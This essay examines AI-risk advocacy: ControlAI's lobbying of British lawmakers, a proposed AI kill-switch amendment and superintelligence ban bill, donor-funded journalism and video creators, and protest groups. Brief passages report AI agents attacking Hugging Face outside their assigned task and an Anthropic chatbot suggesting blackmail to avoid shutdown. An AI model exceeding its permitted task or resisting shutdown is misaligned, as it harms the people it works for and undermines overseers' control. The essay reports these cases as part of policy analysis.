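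The text commits a lawmaker to less than the campaign's publicity suggests. A lawmaker can agree that experts have warned of extinction without agreeing with them. The only policy in the text is regulation that the government had already promised, and it does not mention a prohibition. García Martínez says that ControlAI began arguing for a prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue. By August 2026, ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opened with a call for a prohibition and, further down, listed "over 125 UK lawmakers" as supporters.

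As with Ekō's petition, the text of ControlAI's statement differs from what its organizers want, but a later letter helps to show whether the signatories minded. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban on building superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The statement had 93 signatories at Westminster in May. Labour MP John McDonnell, former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and former head of the civil service Robin Butler signed both texts. Some who signed the letter may not have signed the statement, but the explicit demand still attracted most of the support that the vaguer one had, so ControlAI probably did not trick many lawmakers into appearing to want a ban.

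ControlAI's supporters can want different things. Baroness Berger, a leading supporter, told Kamal Ahmed that success for her would include both official recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, 2026). ControlAI's statement doesn't ask for such investment, and some people worried about superintelligence would oppose it.

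It is harder to establish who paid for the campaign. The Guardian named Jaan Tallinn among its supporters, though a supporter may give money, an endorsement or both. If he is a donor, the campaign depends at least partly on one of the two people who had long been the field's most important funders. Miotti describes the budget as small and asks potential donors to get in touch. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026, so the campaign is cheap compared with national advertising, but the constituents who send emails are unlikely to be paying those salaries.

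### Debates, a "kill switch" and a bill

In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised the threat of superintelligence in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium. Lord Fairfax, a signatory, urged the government to recognize superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His requests match ControlAI's, but he told the House that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, long before ControlAI existed, so at least some signatories were already concerned before the campaign approached them.

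On March 18, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would let the government give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The full text, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), sets three conditions: a network or information system has been compromised, an AI system has caused or contributed to this, and the result could be catastrophic. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data center operators would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown, and could ask the High Court for relief if the minister intervened to enforce these duties.

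UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists eleven co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight of them are also listed as signatories of ControlAI's statement. The other three may have found NC12 easier to support than the statement. The amendment covers attacks by hostile states as well as AI that escapes human oversight, so an MP could back it without any opinion on extinction.

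The Commons did not add NC12 to the bill. MPs debated it on June 16 with a large group of other amendments but never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs voted on three other amendments, rejected them all, and passed the bill.

The idea came back in September, when peers called for emergency powers that included an AI kill switch, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Ministers turned it down within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or build it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is strong if the danger is a superintelligence in California, but weaker if an AI system in a British data center is disrupting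 British hospitals, which is closer to the emergency that NC12 describes.

On October 19, the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill, to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI's lobbying may have contributed to the amendment, and so may the summer's news that OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. It's hard to separate the effects of the two.

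Sobel had meanwhile introduced ControlAI's bigger proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on September 8. It would make developing superintelligence a crime, restrict the technologies that lead to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The bill includes a rough test for superintelligence, which FLI's 2025 statement did not. It covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. A regulator would still have to judge whether a system had this ability before it was finished.

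ControlAI wrote the bill before it had an MP to introduce it. On its campaign page, it described a full draft, prepared with parliamentary lawyers and already presented to the prime minister's office, and told lawmakers that it "would be honoured if you were to field it". Campaign groups often draft bills for MPs, but in this case it is unusually clear who wrote the demand.

The government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. The Commons scheduled this one's next stage, second reading, for November 13. On November 30, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). That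 principle falls well short of a ban, but it is closer to ControlAI's view than a minister's written answer from a year earlier. In that answer, Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) noted "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but said that people must take the possibility seriously.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's results up to May 5, 2026, with those of eight other British campaigns. They chose campaigns that varied in method, size and political context, and recorded how many supporters each recruited, how long it took, how many staff worked on it and how familiar its issue was at the start. They concluded that ControlAI used fewer resources to recruit lawmakers about as fast as the best of these campaigns, and that funding it further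 was among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft. To their credit, they disclose this at the start and invite criticism. Errors in the data are harder for readers to guard against, because the figures on ControlAI come from its own report, website and staff.

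Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held over 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support it signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different uncommitted lawmakers, that rate would produce only 78 signatures, so roughly a third of the signatories must have been supporters before they met ControlAI's staff or signed without a meeting.

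The campaigns are hard to compare because they counted different things. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, while Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. Counting only MPs makes the comparison fairer, and four of the campaigns have usable figures for them.

| Campaign | Aim | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
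| ControlAI | Regulation of the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | About 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

On this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The headline result depends on counting peers and devolved lawmakers. The paper reasonably points out that the Big Ask's supporters signed only an early day motion, which amounts to adding their names to a list. It rates ControlAI's request as a much bigger commitment, but ControlAI's statement reports other people's warnings and repeats a government promise, so it seems only slightly harder to sign.

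A better defense of ControlAI is that its subject was new. The other campaigns began with issues that MPs already knew well, but when ControlAI started, Representative Ted Lieu of California was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Forty-six MPs is an impressive number for such an unfamiliar cause, although two years of front-page news about ChatGPT must have helped.

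Signatures show which lawmakers are willing to put their names to a text, but not how they would vote if their party disagreed, or whether anyone is safer. The Big Ask's proposal appeared in the government's legislative program 18 months after launch and became the Climate Change Act in 2008. Support can also disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, fell from over 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the 2024 election. The paper's conclusion about cost-effectiveness is premature because, as the paper accepts, it remains to be seen whether ControlAI's support will lead to policy. The paper also compares staff numbers rather than spending.

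### Ten thousand emails, five to ten signatures

ControlAI also asks the public to contact lawmakers through an online tool. About a quarter of the 200,000 people on its mailing list live in Britain, and by May 2026 they had sent over 10,000 emails. The evaluation estimates that these emails alone produced about 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails and at most 8% of all signatures.

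ControlAI gives a rosier impression on its home page, where it tells visitors that lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". García Martínez also thinks the emails mattered, because they made the issue more salient to MPs and easier for them to engage with. She may be right, since an MP who receives a dozen emails about superintelligence could be more willing to accept a briefing, and the evaluation would then credit the briefing with the signature. The estimate of 5 to 10 is therefore more like a minimum for the emails' influence. But people sent most of these emails after mid-2025, when dozens of lawmakers had already signed, and peers have no constituents to email them.

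The emails are a form of mobilization, since ControlAI decides what to ask for. On the page about its British work, ControlAI invites people to use the tool to call for legislation prohibiting superintelligence, which is more than the lawmakers asked for in their own statement. According to Miotti, over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent more than 160,000 messages by early 2026, or about five each. Nearly all of these went to American lawmakers, since the British total was just over 10,000 several months later.

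The evaluation treats the public's small role in ControlAI's work as an advantage. Greenpeace knocked on 50,000 doors but had little direct contact with politicians, and its experience suggests that public enthusiasm is hard to turn into commitments from lawmakers. According to the evaluation, ControlAI "sidesteps this conversion problem entirely". That is a fair point if the aim is to collect signatures cheaply, but someone who thinks a small group decides too much about AI would be concerned that the public has so little part in the work.

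Constituents can meet their lawmakers as well as send them prepared emails. A commenter on *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* observed that constituents get meetings much more easily than outsiders do. The forum post *I consider myself a middle of the road person on AI* describes one such meeting, in which an American with no technical background spent half an hour with their local congresswoman. ControlAI now runs local "Citizens Chapters" for people who want to get more involved. If these chapters led to many such meetings, and members gave their own views, an MP would learn a lot more about local opinion than from ten thousand prepared emails.

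### The companies' access to ministers

ControlAI mostly meets MPs and peers who are not ministers and so have little power over policy, while the AI companies mostly meet ministers. Using official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, the evaluation counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone from outside the industry combined. Twelve AI organizations also hired outside lobbying firms, and some hired three.

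These numbers compare two different activities, as the authors acknowledge. Britain doesn't publish MPs' meetings with lobbyists, so there is no public record of how many MPs the companies briefed, and ministers need to talk to businesses in their area. Still, the ratio at the lead department was lopsided, with almost nine industry voices for every other voice. This changes how the elitism critique should apply here, because three policy advisers with no contacts in Parliament are not the most powerful elite with an interest in AI, and without them many lawmakers would have heard nothing about catastrophic risk.

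The imbalance justifies ControlAI's decision to lobby, but it doesn't make ControlAI a representative of the public. Trade unions, patients' groups and civil liberties groups had to share those 28 meetings, and an MP who gives ControlAI half an hour has less time for them.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has repeated the method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one staff member had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months by the spring of 2026. In August, ControlAI listed over 30 Canadian supporters on its home page. Even assuming no further meetings after the spring, that is about 30% of the lawmakers met, compared with nearly half in Britain. The rate may be lower because the Canadian campaign openly seeks to prohibit superintelligence, which is a harder request.

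In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in over 90 congressional offices by the spring of 2026. These briefings had produced fewer public results. Congress is much harder to reach by cold email, and AI companies have far more lobbyists there. For 2024, García Martínez cites 65 federal lobbyists at Meta, 90 at Alphabet, 126 at Amazon and 18 at OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders has since introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which resembles Sobel's bill.

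### Who testifies about catastrophe

Testimony is more open than a briefing. Lawmakers choose the witnesses and can question people with opposing views together, on the record. In May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry. Altman warned that AI could go badly wrong and proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models. In July, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Across the two hearings, two company heads and two eminent professors made the case for taking catastrophe seriously, and all four had signed the extinction statement.

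Campaigners had a much larger part in the Canadian hearings. Miotti says ControlAI's work led to them, and names seven of the witnesses: himself and a colleague, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI, the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, and the researcher David Krueger. Five of the seven worked for ControlAI, MIRI or FLI. A Canadian legislator who wanted independent confirmation of a ControlAI briefing would have found ControlAI's own staff and allies among the witnesses. Others also testified, so the hearings may have been more balanced than this list suggests.

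On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. In his opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He warned that they would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing.

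Kokotajlo used the attack on Hugging Face as evidence. He said that about a thousand AI agents took part and knew that the attack was outside their assigned task. OpenAI had let the outside evaluator METR investigate only one of several such incidents, and for only six days on its premises. The attack gave Kokotajlo a real example of a system acting against its developers' wishes, which witnesses in 2023 had to ask senators to imagine.

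Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency rather than a ban. He also wanted companies to spend less of their computing power on AI research, perhaps 10% instead of the roughly half that recent estimates suggest. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, was interested in making companies liable for harm, according to a commenter on the post who had watched the hearing. Kokotajlo thought liability was necessary but insufficient. Lawmakers at a hearing can favor a different remedy from the one the witness proposes, while those whom ControlAI asks to sign its statement can only accept or decline it.

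The other witnesses the commenter named were Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Chris Painter of METR. Senators had therefore moved away from company executives towards people who criticize or test the companies. But they were still hearing from specialists, so a truck driver who expects AI to take his job would have had to rely on a senator to raise that concern.

### Whether lawmakers' consent is enough

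The argument that briefing lawmakers is enough rests on how representative democracy normally works. Voters don't study most of the questions Parliament decides. They elect people to do this for them and can remove them later. About half of the uncommitted lawmakers who met ControlAI did not sign, so those who did were presumably free to refuse too. The signatories came from rival parties, and some have since argued for a ban in their own words. Browne (2026), a former defense secretary, wrote in a commentary for a defense think tank that no government has an interest in anyone building a technology nobody can control. It would be patronizing to assume he is merely repeating a lobbyist's lines.

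Over a third of ControlAI's 125 signatories were unelected peers, and two signatories were bishops. Critics who object to unrepresentative groups are unlikely to find the House of Lords reassuring, however wise and well informed its members may be. The MPs have a better claim to speak for the public, but superintelligence was barely an issue in the 2024 election that gave them their seats, and few of their constituents had contacted them about it before they signed.

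The lawmakers had also heard mainly one side at the briefing. Members of a citizens' assembly hear experts who disagree, while ControlAI had no reason to bring an opponent. One reader of García Martínez's post warned campaigners against arriving from an "ivory tower" with talking points and ignoring what lawmakers can do. A former policy worker agreed that this was a likely failure. García Martínez recommends compromising on details but not on the central message, and the campaign's demand has moved towards the prohibition that ControlAI wanted.

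The prime minister and his cabinet, the elected lawmakers with the most power, rejected both the kill switch and the ban. If politicians' consent makes ControlAI's demand legitimate, the ministers' refusal must also count against it. ControlAI could answer that ministers hear far more from companies than from anyone else, and that they have not asked voters about a ban. Both points are fair, but the MPs who signed have not asked voters either.

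## Journalists and video creators

ControlAI's staff can meet a few hundred lawmakers, but most voters learn about AI from the news or from people they follow on YouTube and TikTok. Donors worried about catastrophic risk now pay reporters' salaries, offer journalists stories and experts, and train or hire video creators. Journalists and creators have their own audiences and can refuse to repeat a message, so this work might bring in people and concerns that the field had left out. It could also give the same donors less visible influence, especially if audiences don't know who paid.

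### A nonprofit that pays reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, places reporters in established newsrooms to cover AI. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* gives the current terms. Fellows train for about three months and then spend nine at an outlet such as CBS News, Time or MIT Technology Review. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn up to $135,000. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Newsrooms have a financial reason to take part. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary Tarbell was paying.

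Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from two familiar donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of this and Jaan Tallinn 8%. FLI gave $150,000, less than 1%.

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would also fund news organizations directly (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). It gave $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make in partnership with NPR, and $250,000 to an NPR team that covers power and influence. Its earlier grants had ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The topics Tarbell wants to support include lobbying, AI incidents, jobs and AI's potential benefits (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers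 $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Fellows answer to the editors at their host newsrooms. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

These rules stop a donor from dictating a story, but they don't stop Tarbell from choosing reporters who share its donors' concerns. The Tarbell Center's *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, a call for applications posted on an effective altruism forum, described ideal applicants as "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". That is hard to reconcile with Tarbell's assurance, quoted by the Examiner, that it does not select for "ideological alignment". Tarbell's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asked instead for people who were "thinking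 deeply" about the technology's implications. In an appeal to donors, Tarbell also listed journalists' skepticism about large-scale AI risks as one reason newsrooms would neglect the subject. Scientists agree far less about superintelligence than about climate change, which weakens any comparison with funders of climate reporters, who would presumably want those reporters to believe in climate change.

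*Machine Gods* shows how a funder can influence coverage by choosing which journalists to support, without giving orders or changing anyone's mind. In Newton and Roose (2026), *Introducing Machine Gods*, the hosts call their outlook "AI realism" and place it between two extremes, skeptics who think language models have critical flaws and accelerationists who want the technology to advance as fast as possible. They don't treat people who warn of extinction as one of the extremes. They say these people "have been right about a lot of things for a long time", though they also promise to ask what could go right. Tarbell probably didn't give the hosts these views, since they describe taking the same approach on their previous podcast.

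Another funder, the Pulitzer Center, introduces nine journalists from countries including Jordan, Malawi and Indonesia in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Tarbell's partner newsrooms, by contrast, are in Hong Kong, London and five American cities. The Pulitzer fellows will investigate surveillance, AI's physical infrastructure and the models that governments use to make decisions. The Pulitzer Center accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Each fellow can receive up to $25,000, for a maximum total of $225,000, which is less than half the grant to *Machine Gods*.

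### The charge of purchased coverage

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, which they saw as intimidation. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and FLI, which helps fund Tarbell, appeared in it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC News then added a note about the connection.

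OpenAI was right that readers should have known from the start that an organization in the story helped pay for the reporter, even if its share was tiny. But the complaint gave no reason to doubt that the subpoenas existed. Crosson called it "telling" that OpenAI criticized the reporting's funding but not its findings.

The Examiner made a broader accusation, that technology donors were funding newsroom positions for reporters who would amplify the donors' fears. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. It did not compare these articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets, who might well have chosen the same subjects. The donors also paid for reporting on subjects other than extinction. The Examiner's own examples include deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, chatbots that could encourage self-harm, and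 the energy that data centers use. These are close to the present harms that Gebru and Nelson wanted people to take seriously.

Some industry figures say this money has turned the public against AI. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risk as "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money", Transformer reports. Sacks's explanation doesn't fit the polls very well. The public has become most worried about jobs and data centers, while existential risk, these donors' main concern, ranked last among people's concerns in the Seismic Foundation's survey. Tarbell publishes its donors' names, so "dark money" doesn't describe it well either.

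That phrase better describes some of the industry's own groups. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, funds an advocacy group called Build American AI. The group's director told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding him (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). A Leading the Future spokesperson said that neither the network nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

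Tarbell's defenders often point out that the industry spends more. This is clearly true in politics, where Leading the Future alone claims to have raised $140 million. In journalism the sums are closer, and Tarbell has received more than OpenAI and Microsoft have given to a Lenfest Institute program that helps newsrooms use AI. The two companies put in $10 million, according to ProPublica, and OpenAI has since added another $10 million (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Half of each sum came as credits for the companies' own products. The Lenfest money doesn't pay anyone to cover AI companies, though a newsroom that relies on OpenAI's software and cash may hesitate to offend the company.

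Tani, Semafor's media editor, credited the fellows with real scoops, including some critical of Anthropic and some positive about AI, but thought editors "may want to think twice" when trust in the media was so low. Semafor had briefly taken a fellow itself. Tani also asked a media ethics expert for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

The best evidence that the firewalls work may be Transformer, which began inside Tarbell. It has published some of the sharpest criticism of the AI safety movement's insularity, including the complaint that the movement excluded the public by design. Tarbell's donors evidently tolerate criticism of their own field, but Transformer's example doesn't show whether they would keep paying for an outlet that dismissed the extinction risk as imaginary.

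### Briefing reporters

Briefing journalists requires only staff time from a campaign group, and the journalists receive no money. Andrea Miotti counts 18 media publications about superintelligence that resulted from ControlAI's work between December 2024 and January 2026. Newsrooms have rules about gifts and outside pay, but a reporter who gets an idea or an explanation from a campaigner doesn't normally have to mention it. Readers depend on the reporter to call someone who disagrees. AI companies' press offices brief reporters in the same way.

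Training can make reporters better at judging what campaigners and companies tell them. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several Tarbell fellows have interviewed, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. He explained on its fundraising page that these fellows had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer errors than most journalists he had dealt with. He may be right, but he was helping to fund reporters who interview him. Reporters who learned about AI from the field's experts may also call those experts first.

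### Training and paying video creators

Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen founded the Frame Fellowship to train people who make videos about AI risk. Singh had run campaigns with organizations including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and one campaign reached over 2.5 million views through five creators, according to the Frame Fellowship's *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*. He concluded that the field was short of talent. According to *The Frame Fellowship*, the program brings creators to San Francisco for eight weeks, covers their flights, housing, meals and production, and pays them a stipend. A fundraising page on the funding platform Manifund lists Manifund among the fellowship's organizers and ControlAI among its partners.

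The Frame Fellowship's first group of 11 fellows, chosen from over 150 applicants, made more than 260 pieces of content in early 2026. A second group of 14 followed, according to the fellowship's *Meet the Fellows*. Frame later offered to place creators inside AI safety organizations, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. Creators in those placements would be hard to call independent.

Frame requires fellows to devote 60% of their content during the eight weeks to AI's effects on society. Tarbell says it never imposes direct conditions on what its fellows publish, although they already have full-time jobs covering AI. Frame's fellows have some choice of topic, since a video about workplace automation counts as much as one about extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who was born in Kenya and lived mostly in London, posts mainly about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women.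 She told the Inquirer that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". Recruiting her helped Frame reach people whom an AI safety forum would not, and introduced an AI safety crowd to someone who thinks many people will feel AI's effects "in a completely different way".

Other groups pay established creators directly. Doing so can reach far more people than posting on a group's own channel. Miotti reports that ControlAI collaborated on 14 videos with creators who have over 20 million subscribers in total. According to the Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

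Hank Green, SciShow's best-known host, leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. ControlAI paid for time on a trusted channel, evidently without winning its host's agreement. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, so viewers can find out that an episode was sponsored. They are less likely to know that an AI safety group paid for a creator's training, rent or equipment some months earlier.

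The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 content projects since it started a digital media program in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month on creators, according to the program's application form. It spends much more on ordinary advertising. In early 2026, it launched a campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million, according to its *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* (2026).

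### What the messages do to people

Critics of the extinction statement and the pause letter feared that stories about AI ending the world would distract people from the harm it already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

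This is good evidence that a reader's worry about one risk doesn't simply push out worry about another. But the critics were also concerned about competition for grants, legislators' time and front-page space, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. The participants also read headlines that researchers had chosen, whereas someone who follows a channel about AI takeover may see dozens of frightening videos and few replies to them.

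The people who fund creators mostly measure attention. Mox, a San Francisco venue that helped launch Frame, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing and called this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". Singh's team projected in a Manifund proposal that $55,000 would pay for about 275 videos by 100 creators and produce 11 to 14 million views, at $3.90 to $5 per thousand views, compared with $10 to $30 for conventional advertising. View counts don't measure whether people believed a video, remembered it or wanted a law afterwards, and viewers who watch to the end may have already been worried about AI.

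If funders judge videos by views, they reward stronger language. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told creators in Berkeley about his video on an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. The new title drew viewers with the most frightening detail in the paper rather than its main example.

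### John Sherman's two weeks at the Center for AI Safety

CAIS hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement to talk to the public in ordinary language. Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article. He then went on to host a podcast about AI risk. CAIS parted ways with him a little over two weeks after appointing him. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs and burning them down.

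CAIS said that the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut down AI development once they learned that companies were risking their lives for it. He still speaks about AI in very strong terms.

CAIS could hardly have kept Sherman, because it had won signatures from the heads and employees of AI companies and needed lawmakers to trust it. The danger was also real, as became obvious in April 2026 when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. But the episode shows how hard it is for an expert organization to hire a popular voice. Sherman's directness was part of what made him useful, and audiences used to it would have noticed if he had adopted the language of policy papers.

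Sherman also disagrees with the field's institutions, but about which subjects to discuss. He wants campaigners to talk to people who are worried about their children, their jobs or a data center behind the local school. His main concern is still extinction, and he told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". This approach is more welcoming than opening with extinction. But the campaigners have already chosen the goal, and a parent who only wanted safer chatbots could find that her support had gone towards something else.

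### Team Human

In October 2026, CAIS announced Team Human, a campaign that combines popular creators with a carefully limited message. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it a public movement for an international agreement to slow down AI. The two-sentence pledge in Team Human's *#TeamHuman* warns that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". CAIS will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

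Team Human says it is led by creators with more than 300 million subscribers combined. Mark Rober, who makes science and engineering videos, has 83 million, and the educational channel Kurzgesagt has nearly 26 million. The total counts people more than once if they follow several of the channels, and subscribing to a channel doesn't imply support for the campaign. Still, no previous campaign on catastrophic AI risk had supporters with such large audiences outside technology and politics.

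The pledge has no named author. CAIS is a likely source of the wording because it was involved, but Team Human does not credit it with writing the text. The creators are listed as signatories, and a link invites others to sign, which suggests that most of the creators agreed to a finished text. They were also spreading a demand that insiders had developed. Team Human endorses FLI's condition that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI without agreement from scientists and the public. It also notes that the heads of four leading AI companies, and more than 1,300 of their employees, had already called for a slowdown or asked governments to make one possible.

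Their own reasons for signing were more varied. The creator behind Joseph's Machines mentioned the AI models that hacked a company in July 2026, which fits the pledge closely. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and was also worried about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos, who has 12.4 million subscribers, wanted to fight misinformation. Team Human published all three explanations in support of a single demand. The form asks for a postal code so that Team Human can send each signature to the signer's representative. If one of Hoyos's followers signs because of fake videos, the representative will receive a call for an international slowdown but no request for rules about fake videos.

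## Street protest: PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

Few protests about AI and extinction have drawn more than a few hundred people, whereas Team Human's creators have hundreds of millions of subscribers. Three groups have led these protests. PauseAI holds legal demonstrations for a worldwide pause, Stop AI uses nonviolent lawbreaking to oppose superintelligence, and Stop the AI Race rallies outside AI companies in San Francisco. Despite their size, protests matter to the elitism critique because anyone can join, and because giving up an afternoon or risking arrest shows a commitment to the issue that polls and petitions rarely measure.

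### PauseAI and Holly Elmore's argument

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 with a server on the chat platform Discord. The first members held weekly calls, and volunteers then set up groups in their own countries. PauseAI was still tiny in May 2024, when about 20 people, mostly young men, protested outside the British government's technology department. According to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, someone suggested "Later?" when the protesters got stuck on a chant about when they wanted safe AI.

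By June 2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It wants a binding treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to control it. It does not allow members to break the law. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs, is a separate organization with its own leadership and funding.

Elmore came to AI from animal advocacy. In 2023, she argued to other effective altruists that public campaigning was a large missed opportunity. Nearly everyone in the field was doing research or seeking influence inside institutions, she said, so a few more campaigners could make a big difference. She also argued that campaigning was cheap and could attract people who would never have become AI researchers. She herself began working on AI safety only when she could campaign for a pause.

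She also thought the public would find protest easier to understand than the field's usual methods. Protesters don't face the doubts raised by someone who says a technology might kill everyone and then takes a job helping to build it. People may reasonably wonder whether that person means it, or even suspect them of wanting to shape the rules for their employer's benefit.

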